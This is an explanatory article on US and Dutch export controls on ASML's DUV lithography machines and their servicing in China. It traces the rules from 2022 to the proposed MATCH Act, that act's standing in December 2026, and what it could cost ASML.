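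Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, announced the Dutch controls in a letter to parliament on March 8, and they took effect on September 1. The test for lithography machines was overlay, which measures how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below. ASML needed a Dutch license to export an immersion machine with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less, meaning the NXT:2000i and later models. The requirement applied to every destination outside the European Union.

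The regulation also covered software and technology for using these machines. In EU export law, "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair, so ASML could need a license to send a software update or repair instructions from Veldhoven. But the Dutch rules applied to exports and, unlike the American ones, did not restrict the work that citizens could do. A Dutch engineer already in Shanghai needed no permission just to recalibrate a machine.

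It is less clear how the Dutch treated spare parts. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that ASML held Dutch licenses to provide servicing and spare parts in China, which suggests that at least some parts needed a license.

The Dutch government did use its new power to restrict sales. At the start of 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a license to ship two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

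### Did the US release ASML's American staff?

In October 2023, the US revised its rule to largely exempt ASML's American staff from the servicing restrictions. A new exclusion in paragraph (d) of § 744.6, the section on US persons, lifted the restrictions on shipping, facilitating and servicing for advanced fabs for individuals who work for a company based in the United States or in a country in Group A:5 or A:6. The exclusion doesn't apply if the employer is majority-owned by a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Netherlands is in Group A:5, so from November 17, 2023, when the revision took effect, an American employed by ASML could repair a Dutch machine in an advanced fab without a US license.

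The exclusion covers only individuals, so Lam Research could not use it to resume work at YMTC, and ASML's American subsidiaries still had to be careful about what they did in their own name. The controls on goods also remained. An ASML engineer from San Diego could enter the fab, but any American spare part, software or technical data sent there still needed a license.

The effect on ASML's servicing was probably modest, since the company could send other engineers all along. It is not publicly known whether ASML sent its American staff back to these fabs.

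### Zero de minimis, and how the Dutch took over the licenses

The same revision removed the de minimis threshold for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometers, which covered ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Any amount of controlled American content now brought such a machine under the EAR if it was going to a fab for advanced chips. ASML then needed a US license to export it there, although the machine fell just outside the Dutch limit and did not need a Dutch license.

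BIS exempted machines from the zero threshold if the country exporting them has put them on its own control list. The Netherlands could therefore regain the licensing decision by controlling the machines itself, which it did on September 7, 2024. ASML has since applied to the Dutch government, rather than to Washington, for licenses to export the two models. The extended Dutch controls treated software and technology as the 2023 regulation had, and again did not prohibit repairs.

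Two further changes followed the same pattern. In December 2024 BIS claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under a foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to foreign items because they were made with American technology. But it exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. In April 2025 the Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment to their list. ASML said the change would have no additional effect on its business.

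### The request to stop repairs

These controls did not stop ASML from servicing the DUV machines that Chinese fabs had already bought, including many sold before any license requirement existed. In April 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, went to the Netherlands to ask that some of this servicing stop. Wennink said the same month that nothing yet prevented ASML from maintaining its machines in China.

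In August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's servicing and spare-parts licenses when they expired at the end of the year. Prime Minister Dick Schoof said only that talks were under way and that the government would consider ASML's economic interests. A week later the government announced the license requirement for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, but it did not announce a general stop to repairs.

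The Dutch may have refused individual licenses without announcing it. But servicing clearly continued on a large scale, because American campaigners were still complaining about it two years later. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, a US foreign policy group that supports the bill, describes Dutch servicing of machines in China as part of a gap in the controls.

The table shows what each step did to sales and to upkeep.

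| Measure | New DUV machines | Upkeep of machines in China |
|---|---|---|
| US rule, October 2022 | Mostly outside it | License for US persons and American parts at advanced fabs |
| Dutch rule, September 2023 | License for NXT:2000i and later | License for some software and technology, and apparently some parts |
| US revision, November 2023 | License for NXT:1970i and 1980i going to advanced fabs | Individuals at ASML released; American parts still need a license |
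| Dutch extension, September 2024 | License for NXT:1970i and 1980i | As in 2023, now for these models too |
| Dutch extension, April 2025 | No change | No general stop to repairs |

### What would the MATCH Act do?

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate in April 2026. The bill would require the US government to seek matching controls from allies that produce chipmaking equipment, and to impose its own controls on companies from allies that did not comply.

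The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines servicing much more broadly than BIS did in 2022. BIS listed maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishment. The act adds installation, calibration, software updates, diagnosis, training, process adjustments and passing on good maintenance practice. It also explicitly covers remote work, so a phone call in which an engineer in Veldhoven explained how to correct an overlay error would count as servicing.

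The bill also goes beyond the building-by-building test of the 2022 rule. It covers every facility of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong and Huawei, as Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* confirms, and any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips. At these sites the servicing restriction applies to practically any foreign machine, including an old DUV machine in one of SMIC's mature fabs, because the bill reaches items with any American content and even items containing chips presumably made with American technology.

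At other Chinese-owned fabs, the bill would restrict servicing of certain kinds of equipment, including all immersion machines. It is more lenient toward existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. But their exemption from the countrywide controls mentions only "exports", so it is unclear whether ASML could freely service immersion machines there.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the US government could give an ally taking concrete steps one extension of up to 90 days. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, the Dutch would have until May 30, 2027, or August 28 with the extension. After that, the Commerce Department would have to require US licenses for the machines and for servicing them. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, it would do this through the foreign direct product rule, and a company that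 ignored the rule could in theory be fined, have assets seized and lose American technology.

The Senate version puts more weight on a diplomatic agreement and on incentives for allies, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would expire after five years.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The MATCH Act's supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the July plan to include it with two other export control bills. The final push came from a dispute about AI chips, not lithography. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus on limiting chip exports after a spy scandal involving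 Nvidia (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to put the three bills in the defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress still had to pass the package and planned a final vote before its holiday recess.

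Negotiators had by then softened the part on servicing, which Faisal describes as a change from an outright ban to a requirement for US permission. The versions introduced in April already provided for licenses, but with a policy of denying them, which amounts to a ban. The concession therefore probably concerns how the US would judge applications, and its value to ASML depends on the final wording and on how many licenses officials grant. Even the softer version would partly close the 2022 gap, because Dutch engineers who needed no license then would need US permission.

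### What could it cost ASML?

JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). ASML expected China to account for about a fifth of its sales in 2026. If that share stayed the same in 2028, the loss would equal about half of ASML's Chinese sales.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher estimate of up to $9 billion of sales at risk. That is close to all the sales ASML expected in China in 2026, including those to foreign-owned fabs, so it is best read as an upper limit. IO+ also published it in October, when the bill still amounted to a ban on servicing. Neither estimate shows how much of the loss would come from servicing alone.

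### Would Chinese fabs decline or build their own machines?

Supporters of the bill argue that China's reliance on foreign servicing for its existing machines is a weakness. According to the Vandenberg Coalition, China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands, and they need constant servicing from ASML. A servicing ban might gradually reduce the output of these machines, which a ban on new sales would not affect. The sponsors also want foreign toolmakers to face the same restrictions as American ones, which already cannot serve advanced Chinese fabs.

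Chinese fabs could still call on ASML's other engineers after 2022, so their experience since then is little guide to how quickly the machines would decline without any. A fab that lost all of ASML's engineers would be in a much worse position, especially when it needed a part that only ASML or its suppliers make. It could prepare by stockpiling parts during the 150 to 240 days that the bill gives allies to respond. The bill addresses this risk by requiring officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

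ASML calls the bill a bad idea and says a blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, and China was trying to make its own lithography machines long before this bill. But the argument is somewhat persuasive for mature fabs, which make simpler chips. They have little reason to risk their output on an unproven Chinese machine as long as ASML keeps its existing machines running. If they could no longer rely on ASML, Chinese toolmakers would gain customers and could improve their machines on those customers' production lines.

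The sponsors respond by proposing to restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers as well. The bill treats the toolmakers' factories as covered facilities, so they would have trouble buying American and allied components. That could slow them down, but it would also give them a reason to replace those components. Both sides could be right, since Chinese fabs could lose output in the first years and China could still become less dependent on ASML later.

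The US would also lose some information if servicing ended. When a commenter on the 2022 rule doubted that anyone could track machines after delivery, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporters typically have staff on site to help operate them. A supplier that withdraws its staff is less likely to notice when a fab moves a machine or starts making more advanced chips.

### Who gets to decide?

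The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's authority over ASML's sales, which it called unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported in November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). It also cited the economic risk to the company, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Dutch members of parliament backed the government, and some wanted European measures to protect companies like ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should settle export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed.

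These objections are compatible with strict controls, and the Netherlands already had its own. The bill starts with diplomacy and lets the US lift its controls once an ally adopts equivalent ones, but the ally has little to negotiate about, because the US will impose the same controls on its companies if it doesn't agree within 150 days. In 2023 and 2024 the Dutch could at least decide which machines to add and whether to leave repairs alone. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the bill's breadth and diplomatic method raise serious questions for European allies. 葉 also cites a senior European official who said the White House described the bill as Congress's own initiative when the EU raised the matter.

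### Did the 2022 order foreshadow all this?

ASML's order and the MATCH Act both concern servicing as well as sales, and both reach mature fabs that the 2022 rule did not restrict. These similarities can make the order look like the first step toward the later controls.

The Dutch, however, would quite possibly have restricted sales of the best DUV machines even if ASML had never sent its email. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, recommended that the US work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China immersion machines as well as EUV. In July 2022, three months before the order, Bloomberg reported that American officials were pressing the Dutch to stop sales of DUV machines to China. The Dutch had also given in to US pressure over EUV in 2019 without any such order.

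The US rule itself is more likely to have influenced the later controls. Washington restricted its own toolmakers first and then asked its allies to follow, as ChinaTalk also describes. American companies that had lost Chinese customers had a reason to demand the same restrictions on ASML. This pressure would have existed whether ASML stopped serving all its Chinese customers for a few weeks or only those with advanced fabs.

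The connection with 2022 is closer for servicing. The earlier American requests that became public were about sales, while the October 2022 rule also targeted maintenance. ASML's order showed that a supplier could quickly withdraw some of its staff, but this did not end servicing because the company's other engineers remained. The April 2024 request and the MATCH Act were both aimed at those engineers. The US did not tighten its restrictions steadily, however, since in 2023 it let ASML's American employees return to the work that the order had stopped.

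The order probably had little influence on the Dutch, because American pressure over DUV came before it and the later Dutch controls did not restrict most servicing. Schreinemacher's letter of March 2023 does not settle the question, because it names neither ASML nor China.
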